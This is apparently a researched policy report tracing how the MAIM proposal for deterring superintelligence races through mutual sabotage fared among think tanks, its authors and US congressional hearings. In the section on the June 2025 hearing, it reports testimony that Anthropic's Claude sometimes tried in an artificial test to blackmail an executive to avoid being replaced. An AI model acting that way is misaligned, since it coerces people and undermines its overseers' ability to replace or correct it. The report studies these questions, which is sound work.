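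Schmidt still expected China and the United States to cooperate eventually, but his reason differed from the paper's. In the paper, rivals have a reason to negotiate because they can sabotage each other's projects. At the summit, he said it might take a tragedy, "hopefully a small one", such as an AI-assisted biological attack, to bring Chinese and American leaders together. He added that he was describing this, not endorsing it.

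The other event was the debate at the American Museum of Natural History. One of the panellists was Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants an international treaty against building superintelligence. Schmidt said he had written papers on superintelligence but did not explain what he had proposed in them. He said humanity would have to decide what to allow once AI could improve itself, and he expected serious regulation by then. The paper draws a similar line but relies on sabotage rather than regulation to enforce it. The host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, raised mutual assured destruction in his closing remarks, arguing that it had led the Cold War powers to negotiate. Schmidt had already given his last answer, so he had no chance to respond.

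None of this shows that Schmidt has given up on MAIM, and he may have defended it in other interviews or essays. The Special Competitive Studies Project would also be a natural place for him to develop the idea, but the project recommendation he cited to Congress in 2025 was about fusion.

### Wang and Hendrycks

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. When he testified, Scale AI was worth nearly $14 billion, and its customers included leading AI companies and the US government. He gave the committee a plan with four themes, "dominate, unleash, innovate, and promote". Under "dominate", he asked for a national AI data reserve and for government data in a form that AI systems could use. The word seems an odd choice for a co-author of a paper against bids for AI dominance, though dominating in data is a much smaller ambition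 than sole control of superintelligence.

Representative Richard Hudson asked Wang how an unreliable power grid would affect investment. Wang replied that training large AI systems needs continuous power, and that an adversary able to take down the grid could badly damage America's ability to compete. He wanted the country to fix this weakness, and Schmidt's written testimony also asked for much more spending on the grid's cybersecurity. Hendrycks had pointed to the same weakness in his March interview with Frazier and colleagues, but he sees it as part of what makes deterrence possible. Wang and Schmidt, his co-authors, were asking Congress to remove one of the weaknesses that MAIM relies on, though there are good reasons to protect a grid that have nothing to do with AI. Hudson had just described an attack on two substations in his district that left thousands without power for days, and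 one of his constituents died.

Later in 2025 Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's superintelligence work. This does not strictly contradict the paper, which opposed a government monopoly project rather than private research, but it puts him in an awkward position. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most leading AI companies are planning for the autonomous AI research that rivals would have most reason to sabotage. If Meta is among them, Wang may now be running one of the targets. He signed neither the Time article nor the September 2025 defence of MAIM, but that does not show whether he changed his mind, and he may have said more about MAIM since joining Meta.

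Of the three, Hendrycks did the most to promote the idea. He wrote the Time article with Schmidt and gave at least three interviews about the paper in March 2025. In September he published *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Neither Schmidt nor Wang signed it, though Hendrycks may never have asked them. In a note on a repost of the essay, Khoja wrote that it was perhaps a better argument for AI deterrence than the original paper.

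The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds, so he did not have to persuade an outside editor that the idea still deserved attention. Its authors concede that building superintelligence "is not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", and expect norms to change as national security experts grasp the danger. They also write, without naming anyone, that many analysts in the American national security establishment already know the main points of their argument.

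Hendrycks and Khoja argue that US cyber forces need little excuse to prepare attacks on foreign data centres, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their job. If so, even a leaked American plan to disable a Chinese data centre would not show that anyone had followed the paper.

Hendrycks also had an industry tie when the paper came out, as a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in September 2026, Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. The essay's title and summary don't mention deterrence, and the threat it describes comes from people inside the companies, whereas MAIM is mainly about rival states. A single essay on another subject doesn't suggest that he has abandoned MAIM, though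 it isn't part of a sustained campaign for it either.

### Endorsements

The warmest endorsement came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also made a submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi praised the recommendations as bolder, smarter and more practical than any earlier approach to AI and national security. He described the paper as a call to action and not a theoretical exercise.

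The fund's praise for the paper is little evidence of what anyone in government thought of it, because the fund is the lead author's own advocacy arm and would almost certainly have backed the paper regardless. Its statement does describe MAIM accurately, so the fund was promoting the whole strategy and not only its more familiar parts.

Support from a retired general or a former national security official with no tie to the authors would mean much more, but none has turned up. The fund's statement quotes only Krovi, although an outside endorsement would have been an obvious addition if the fund had one. The Daily Caller News Foundation ran a headline about a warning from "Defense, Tech Leaders" but interviewed only Hendrycks. The closest thing to independent support in the press was a qualified commentary in the Washington Examiner by Sebastien Laye, who is an economist and entrepreneur,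 not a former official. This is weak evidence that support was missing, because a former official could have backed the idea in a speech or interview that drew little notice.

### Attention or private influence

Schmidt's name clearly brought the paper attention. It is harder to judge whether it also brought influence, because his private conversations leave few records. At the April hearing he mentioned an informal group that discussed AI safety every week, and a year later he said that he ran one. At the Abundance Summit he said that he spends "lots of time with governments". He told the TED audience that Kissinger had asked him and Craig Mundie, another co-author of *Genesis*, to hold unofficial talks with the Chinese, and that these were under way. He said the Chinese raised American limits on advanced chips more than any other issue. He could have explained MAIM in any of these conversations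 without leaving a public record.

The best-documented example of how Schmidt used his access is the Library of Congress talk, where a conversation with lawmakers led to a public hearing before a full House committee. At the hearing he asked for more electricity, skilled immigrants and lighter regulation, and urged that America reach superintelligence first. People remembered the request for electricity, which one of his interviewers at the Abundance Summit called a turning point in the history of AI.

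Schmidt's name probably got the paper noticed, but he probably had other priorities when he had lawmakers' attention. He may have been pressing MAIM on officials in private while telling Congress to win the race, since a televised hearing would be a poor place to discuss a threat of sabotage. But discretion does not explain his silence before the committee very well, because he described the bombing of a data centre on a TED stage that same week and at a Washington expo in June.

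## Think-tank and strategy papers

The only outside experts in the March 2025 press coverage came from RAND, and RAND researchers also published an early full reply to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The reply shows that specialists took the proposal seriously, but it is poor evidence that the idea had spread, since any reply has to mention the proposal it answers. Mentions in papers on other subjects, such as crisis planning or AI safety policy, are better evidence, because analysts writing about those subjects don't need to bring up MAIM and would probably do so only if it had become part of the field's ordinary vocabulary.

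### Replies to the proposal

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) rejected MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published on 13 March, about a week after the MAIM paper. They did so mainly because they found the threat of sabotage hard to believe and dangerous to rely on. Mazarr later restated their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and AI development has no obvious point at which to strike. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to prevent the attack, which would reward the racing that MAIM is supposed to discourage. They warned that the likely result was "a hair-trigger balance of AI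 terror".

Hendrycks seems to have a much smaller attack in mind than one on RAND's hundreds of targets, which sound more like a country's whole AI industry. In his March 2025 interview, he talked about disabling the power plant that supplies a data centre. An attacker who wants to stop a bid for superintelligence may only need to stop the leading project. The threat's credibility therefore depends a good deal on how many other sites could take over the work after one fails.

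The RAND researchers also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford breaks the theory into the claims that China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and that the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight. If both are true, the United States has to choose between continuing to race, at the risk of military strikes, and seeking an agreement.

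### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had joined Wildeford in criticising MAIM. His later analysis, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is milder and more thorough. In it he distinguishes two claims that he thinks some of the replies confused: a prediction that MAIM will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that people try to bring about a world in which both countries advance slowly and safely under the threat of sabotage.

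He tests the prediction by splitting it into three claims and giving each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
2. China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%.

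Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but his own definitions put that chance at 42% (0.7 × 0.6), because his second claim is true only if the attacks cause a delay of that length. The 25% is better read as the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat. His calculation also leaves out the case that MAIM's proponents would most like to see, where the United States expects an attack and never races, so China has no reason to strike. He mentions this possibility but does not give it a probability.

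Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because its spies are capable and American security is weak. He also thinks that an acceleration lasting months or years would give China time to react. But influential people in China are more doubtful than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could see the progress and still draw the wrong conclusion. An early superintelligence might also fail to cancel nuclear deterrence, since disabling most of a rival's missiles could still leave dozens of warheads ready for launch.

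On the second claim, Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs, through unattributed sabotage and the assassination of leading researchers, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. China would have a strong motive to attack, because no promise the United States made before superintelligence could bind it afterwards. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the rules for American models forbid them from helping to overthrow foreign governments. However, China would also fear retaliation, and it might prefer to copy the leader's models and stay close behind.

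China would also struggle to say what would trigger an attack, since the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually and never cross an obvious line. Delaney responds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down either, yet he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

The third claim depends on American politics. Delaney thinks the public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a president could present a retreat as a decision about safety. But hawks might win the argument, or officials might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. He also suggests that sabotage might work without destroying anything, because the Pentagon might not dare to rely on American models if China planted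 hidden flaws in them, or merely claimed to have.

Delaney does not say whether a world under MAIM would be desirable. He thinks reasonable people could disagree, because the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. He therefore gives two incompatible sets of recommendations. Those who prefer MAIM should build data centres in remote places, avoid the highest level of cybersecurity and draw up contingency plans for halting a rival's AI development. Those who prefer an American race should harden the data centres, spread training across several sites and promise severe retaliation. Research on how to verify that a rival is keeping to a limit is useful in both cases.

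Delaney mostly amends MAIM rather than adopting or rejecting it. He considers it a real possibility, though less likely than not, and doubts that it would last without verification, because a country that cannot confirm that its rival is holding back has a reason to break out first.

### Watching a rival's progress

A government can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows the project is close to success. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 14 August 2025, gives four reasons why a government may not know this.

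The commentary's most basic objection is that governments may be watching the wrong things. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises computing power, chips and data centres, which are large and fairly easy to see. Progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see from outside. The commentary's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials in Washington.

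Another difficulty is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence services understood it. The work is also spread among many organisations. The commentary counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some with several sites, and more in Europe. China's spies probably have an easier job than Western ones, because security at Western laboratories is poor, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government with wide powers of surveillance.

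The last difficulty is that spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so espionage meant to keep the peace could speed up the race. Each country would also have reason to spread false information that understates its own progress.

These problems can lead to two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act. Because the second error could be fatal, a frightened government would lean towards attacking early. Its rival would know this and have a reason to attack first.

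The commentary nevertheless concludes that "MAIM could work", but only if governments track a wider range of indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action. It is the most favorable of the replies. This may be partly because it appeared in the magazine Hendrycks edits, although the magazine did publish a serious criticism of his idea.

AI Frontiers also objects that the automated inspections suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* need technology that does not yet exist and might arrive too late. The objection is fair, though conventional spying would still be possible in the meantime.

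### An alternative from RAND

Mazarr's essay goes further than the 2025 commentary by proposing a replacement for MAIM. The essay is undated, but it mentions recent events on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, which suggests it was written in early 2026.

MAIM assumes that one country could suddenly leap to superintelligence and then dominate everyone else. Mazarr thinks this will probably never happen. He expects many small steps, with progress coming sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for experiments, and factories would still need time to make new products. He therefore sees no single moment at which one side would gain absolute power and a preventive attack would be justified. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted pathogen or a cyberattack on infrastructure, which bombing a foreign data centre would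 do nothing to prevent.

He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. He considers this last measure the most important. It includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which would make MAIM's threat less effective.

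Mazarr also argues that MAIM's reliance on pre-emption contradicts the lesson of the Cold War, when nuclear peace held because neither side could win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in this way but dispute that the difference makes their theory unstable.

Mazarr's own plan is for the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. But if China did the same, both would know less, and he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His plan would still be safer than MAIM if he is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If it arrives quickly, concealment could make each side more afraid of what the other is hiding.

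The replies come from a small group. Mazarr wrote one with two RAND colleagues and another alone, and Delaney and Wildeford worked together on their early criticism. The other reply appeared in Hendrycks's magazine. The proposal interested specialists in deterrence and AI policy, some of whom returned to it months later, but the replies are not evidence that it reached people outside that circle.

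### A plan to stop China

The closest parallel among papers on other questions is *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on 27 August 2026. Stokes was a national security official in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

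Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from developing AGI. In a passage quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), he writes that a country behind in the race could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack, and that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Sabotage by a country about to lose the race, with cyberattack as a less risky option than bombing, is also a large part of MAIM.

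The summary and introduction do not mention MAIM, and none of the five search terms would find the recommendation to stop China. "Deter" matches only "deterioration", in a passage about social cohesion. Stokes uses "intervene" for action against China, so only someone who reads the recommendation would see the parallel with MAIM.

Stokes's recommendation concerns only what the United States might do to China, whereas MAIM exposes both countries to sabotage. He also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first, which would help the United States catch up but would not keep either country from racing. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and this weakens the main motive for a preventive attack.

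Stokes may have known *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is plausible because an American plan to disable Chinese AI is so unusual. But a specialist in Asian security could also have reached the idea through ordinary military planning, particularly after Iran's attacks on data centres that March. The recommendation is moderately good evidence that sabotage had become a respectable subject for a think tank, but weak evidence that MAIM was responsible. It does not commit CNAS, which takes no institutional positions and leaves conclusions to its authors.

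Nine months earlier CNAS had published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report on how the American government should prepare for dangerous AI. The report calls for federal officials to know more about what AI companies are doing, change policy faster and respond better to accidents. It recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving more money to the government's AI testing centre. It also proposes working with other countries, including adversaries, to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

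The report's summary, introduction and recommendations mention neither MAIM nor sabotage. "Malfunction" does appear, in a warning, unrelated to enemy action, that advanced AI might fail and cause massive damage. The omission is weak evidence that MAIM did not influence the report, because the report is mostly about the government's relations with American companies. However, the report recommends contingency plans for AI emergencies, and a foreign attack on a leading laboratory would have been an obvious one to include.

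### Sabotage as the bad outcome

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND on 1 June, uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. Root begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

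Root's abstract parallels MAIM without naming it, but sabotage does not keep the peace in his basic game. The countries carry it out and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Root finds that repetition makes the AGI race less stable, as do pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, repetition can sometimes sustain cooperation. If each player threatens to defect forever after one betrayal, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the weight a player gives to the next round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperative rival, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. A possible explanation for Root's finding is that a country expecting one breakthrough to settle the contest has little reason to fear punishment in later rounds.

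Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once he adds dangers that threaten both players, such as misuse of AI, loss of control or the spread of the technology to others.

In another RAND paper, the "AGI Rideout" strategy of April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, as Mazarr does. They also want to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and they say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI progress.

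The abstract does not mention MAIM, but Karl Mueller knew about it because he had co-written the March 2025 commentary. He was also one of six contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND produced in September 2025 with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller first criticised MAIM and then proposed resilience, which suggests that the MAIM paper may have had some influence by provoking its opponents, though a defence analyst might well have recommended resilience anyway.

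### Doubts about deterrence and arms control

Some writers dispute the reasons a country would have for sabotage. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, argues that armies using AGI would still face many of the problems that make decisive victory difficult in modern war. If policymakers agree, they will have less reason to race or keep secrets, and preventive conflict over AGI "should be unlikely". MAIM would then be largely unnecessary. The argument depends on what policymakers believe, and a frightened government might attack even if its fears were exaggerated.

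An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that governments may consider losing their sovereignty worse than nuclear war, so mutual assured destruction no longer restrains them. It concludes that deterrence cannot save anyone in a winner-takes-all race and that countries have to change the structure of the contest. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, shares the article's fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. They disagree about the leading country, which "Superintelligence Strategy" expects to hold back. If losing the race is worse than war, the country behind may be willing to attack, but the leader may also be willing to keep racing under attack.

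The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, opposes any arms control for AI. It calls treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over industrial inputs. It also argues that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, and would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else while it tried to speed up. These objections also apply to MAIM's longer-term aim of verified restraint. They don't support the threat of sabotage, though, and NIPP's emphasis on industrial competition is closer to an argument for racing.

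### What the papers did with the idea

The table below includes two commentaries from the earlier discussion of press coverage, one by Daley and one by Martin and Kelly. "Contrary argument" means the same as "contrary policy" but is used for writers who hold no office. An entry that mentions an abstract, summary or introduction covers only that part of the document.

| Document | Date | Kind of finding | Use made of the idea |
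|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues | March 2025 | Named use | Reject it as lacking credibility and unstable |
| Wildeford | Undated | Named use | Doubts that it would work |
| AI Frontiers | August 2025 | Named use | Amends it to improve observation |
| Delaney | Undated, after September 2025 | Named use | Amends it; gives it about a 25% chance |
| Egan and colleagues | November 2025 | Silence in summary, recommendations and introduction | None |
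| Mazarr | Undated, probably early 2026 | Named use | Rejects it in favour of restraint and resilience |
| Frelinger and Mueller | April 2026 | Contrary argument in abstract | Recommend resilience without limits on progress |
| Root | June 2026 | Unnamed parallel in abstract | Treats mutual sabotage as a harmful equilibrium |
| Daley, War on the Rocks | August 2026 | Not named in headline or summary | Draws warnings from the history of arms control |
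| CNAS | August 2026 | Unnamed parallel, with no mention by name in summary or introduction | Recommends an exercise on stopping China's AGI |
| Martin and Kelly, Just Security | November 2026 | Not named in headline or summary | Argue for mutual restraint |
| *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* | Undated | Contrary argument | Expects little reason for preventive conflict |
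| Lowy Institute | Undated | Contrary argument | Denies that deterrence can stop the race |
| NIPP | Undated, after July 2025 | Contrary argument | Opposes arms-control logic for AI |

All five papers that use the name are replies to the proposal. Three reject or doubt it, and two amend it. The sample is small, and papers outside it may well use the name. Authors usually credit their sources in the body or notes, so the name's absence from Root's abstract means little. Its absence from both the summary and the introduction of a report on how the United States might stop China's AGI is slightly more significant.

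Writers who rejected the proposal still took it seriously. Mazarr calls MAIM "compelling" and credits it with starting a necessary debate, and AI Frontiers compares it to the early theories that prepared the way for nuclear deterrence. Although none of the writers recommended it unchanged, this is a respectable reception for a proposal from outside the usual defence institutes.

### From sabotage to agreed restraint

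Interest in verification and restraint grew, but it did not replace interest in sabotage. The clearest evidence is Stokes's August 2026 report, in which he recommended both diplomatic channels with China on AI and an exercise on stopping China by other means. He argues that rivalry and some coordination will have to coexist, and that policymakers should manage the tension between them.

Verification was also part of the debate early on. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed inspections in March 2025, and AI Frontiers discussed that August whether governments could observe each other well enough. Some writers have since stopped treating the threat of attack as the way to obtain restraint. Mazarr would begin with promises not to attack. Martin and Kelly present restraint as the rational choice for both countries, and Root sees shared danger as creating conditions for cooperation. If any of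 them is right, countries could cooperate as Hendrycks wants without the sabotage he thinks must come first.

At RAND, the more noticeable shift was towards resilience, which requires no agreement with China. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) call more broadly for a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough to build something better. They describe the existing debates as polarised. That description fits, since one analyst proposed a pledge never to attack foreign AI projects and, within months, another proposed an exercise on how to stop one.

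Diplomacy probably explains some of the new interest in verification. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The prospect of negotiations gave analysts good reason to study how either side could check compliance, whether or not they had read about MAIM.

Think tanks may also have given MAIM far more attention than the governments they were meant to advise. Mazarr called it probably the most widely discussed answer to the dangers of the transition to superintelligence, but he saw little sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking in its terms. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese officials expected a long competition in which putting AI to use would matter as much as building the most capable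 model.

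## Hearings, bills and laws in the US Congress

Congressional records support fairly well Mazarr's impression that Washington was not thinking in terms of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Members came closest to the idea on 25 June 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Witnesses and members discussed superintelligence, red lines for China and attacks on data centres. But nobody in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mentioned MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy* or its authors, or used the word "sabotage".

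Web searches of hearing records through 2026 for the term, the paper's title and its authors' names also found no mention of the idea by name. Schmidt and Wang had not mentioned the paper in their testimony that April. The searches could have missed a passing remark or a witness's written answer submitted after a hearing.

### Mark Beall's two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who is president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, gave the written testimony closest to the paper's argument. He argued that the United States was in two AI races with China. One is for an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and he wanted America to "dominate" it. The other is a race to artificial superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation" and said "cannot be won – only survived". He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the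 superpowers stepped back from nuclear war.

This is close to the diagnosis in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also accepts ordinary economic and military competition but argues that a race to superintelligence endangers the country that is ahead. Beall expected a crisis if "any nation" built superintelligence under present conditions, though he worried most about a hostile nation doing so. He thought a treaty might be necessary and wanted the United States to be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing. If the two countries could verify compliance, he said, "then maybe there could be a deal".

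Beall did not explain why Beijing would accept an agreement on superintelligence. In the paper, each country has leverage because it can wreck the other's project. Beall's message to Beijing was that America would out-compete it commercially and militarily but was willing to talk about superintelligence. In the missile crisis, both sides stepped back because each could destroy the other, and Beall identified no equivalent threat for a crisis over AI. MAIM would have filled this gap, so its absence is more noticeable in his testimony than in a speech about chip sales. He may not have known the paper, or he may have disagreed with it. His testimony resembles the paper in its diagnosis and its hope for verification, but he did not cite the paper or mention sabotage.

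His two races are also harder to separate than he suggested. Both use the same chips, data centres and researchers, so a Chinese analyst who saw America dominate the first could reasonably conclude that it was also competing in the second. Any verification would require a way to distinguish them.

Beall's spoken statement was milder than his written testimony. He left out the treaty and the line about a race that countries can only survive, and he promised a list of urgent steps "to assure American victory". He would consider talks with China only if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He also asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of its use as a weapon.

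### The other witnesses

Beall spoke for himself and his organisation, and inviting him did not mean the committee shared his views. The other two witnesses had different priorities.

Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) described a competition that would last decades and worried that America might "take counsel of our fears" and slow down. He called for both a strong offence and a strong defence. By "offence" he seems to have meant government demand for AI, much as Schmidt had used the word in April to mean investment.

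The third witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. He thought AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He told the committee that in an artificial test Anthropic's model Claude had sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and that models from every major AI company behaved similarly. He wrote that Americans could manage such risks at home "but can't manage it in China".

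The paper proposes countering that danger with the threat of sabotage. Clark proposed stronger export controls, more government testing of models and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Of these, only the export controls would directly affect what Chinese developers could build.

### What the members asked

Several members asked questions to which MAIM would have been an obvious answer. Neal Dunn asked Mahnken whether there were any "strategically destabilizing red lines" to watch for in Chinese AI. Mahnken worried that Chinese commanders might trust algorithms too much and start a war they could not win.

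Nathaniel Moran asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall named automated research, the point at which a system could "build itself and build its successors". The paper draws its line in almost the same place. To address the danger, Beall proposed that the American government test AI systems and hire people who understood them, but nobody asked what the United States should do if China crossed the line. Moran had also asked how America could best use automated research while keeping it from China, but under MAIM an American project of that kind would be as much a target as a Chinese one.

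Jill Tokuda raised the possibility of China or Russia losing control of their own AI, which would affect the whole world no matter how careful the United States was. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

Seth Moulton wanted something like a Geneva Convention to limit adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken thought the world was "so far from that at this point". Beall replied that AI might invent new missiles or missile defences and upset the strategic balance. This is close to the paper's warning about weapons that cancel nuclear deterrence. Moulton's time ran out just as Beall began to discuss superintelligence.

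The word "deter" came up once, when Zach Nunn asked how government and industry could "disrupt, deter, and compete with" what China was doing around the world. Clark talked about government use of AI and about technical standards that would help American companies sell abroad.

Dusty Johnson asked whether building data centres overseas was risky, and Mahnken added a little later, unprompted, that they were "also going to be targets". Johnson then thanked the witnesses and gave up the rest of his time, so the committee never discussed whether to harden data centres or whether their vulnerability might restrain both countries. Eight months after the hearing, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

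Three months after the paper warned against a Manhattan Project for AI, Ritchie Torres argued for that policy. He wanted the country to "pursue AI dominance with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. When he asked Clark whether the comparison was a good one, Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had created frontier AI, but agreed that the most powerful systems should eventually be in the United States "under the full U.S. security umbrella". Neither considered how China might react. Another member, Nunn, also used the comparison approvingly, calling AI the Manhattan Project of his generation.

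The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quotes Peter Wildeford, an early critic of MAIM, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". If he was right, the fact that no one there mentioned MAIM is fairly good evidence that, by the summer of 2025, the idea either had not reached the members most interested in AGI or had not impressed them.

### What worried Congress in 2026

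Later hearings were mostly about chips, theft and hacking. At a House hearing in December 2025, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), members of both parties understood that AI was about to make cybersecurity much worse but did not know how to prevent it. The following month the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing about the AI "arms race". *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony from that hearing published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, focused on advanced chips that American companies wanted to sell to China. Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) also concentrated on export controls, as a way to preserve America's advantages.

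On 16 April 2026 the select committee returned to AI with a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology. Representative André Carson said the June 2025 hearing had made clear that the stakes of the competition could not be higher. Chan (2026), a witness from the Brookings Institution, told the committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". If so, there may currently be no Chinese bid for superintelligence to sabotage. Chan's claim also supports Delaney's point that Beijing might misjudge American progress.

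The same day, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on the roundtable, describes a wide range of concerns. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari objected to the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. Min expected "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on ordinary people.

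Some participants in the roundtable worried about catastrophe. Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced ahead. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Beall, according to the news report, warned that America could lose its competitive edge, which was the concern of his first race. The report mentions no discussion of Iran's strikes on data centres six weeks earlier, but it is short, so the subject may have come up.

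*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a transcript of a Homeland Security hearing held on 4 June. The chairman, Andy Ogles, was mainly worried about AI models that find unknown software flaws faster than people can. He asked members to imagine such a model being used by the Chinese hackers already inside American power and water systems. He also feared that the rest of the world would come to depend on free Chinese models, some of them copied from American ones with the safeguards removed.

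Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, reported in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, the first confirmed case her group had seen. She also reported that a group with suspected links to China had used AI agents to probe technology companies in Asia. She expected defenders to benefit from AI eventually, but thought attackers might have the initiative in the short term.

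Her forecast is relevant to the early doubts about how much damage cyberattacks could do to an AI project. AI that finds flaws quickly should make it easier to break in, although stopping a large project for months is much harder. Ogles and Joyce discussed this ability only as a threat to American infrastructure, as one would expect given that the subcommittee's job is to protect it. Neither suggested that the United States might use it to deter a rival's AI project. The armed services and intelligence committees would be more natural places to discuss an American threat of sabotage, and they can meet in private.

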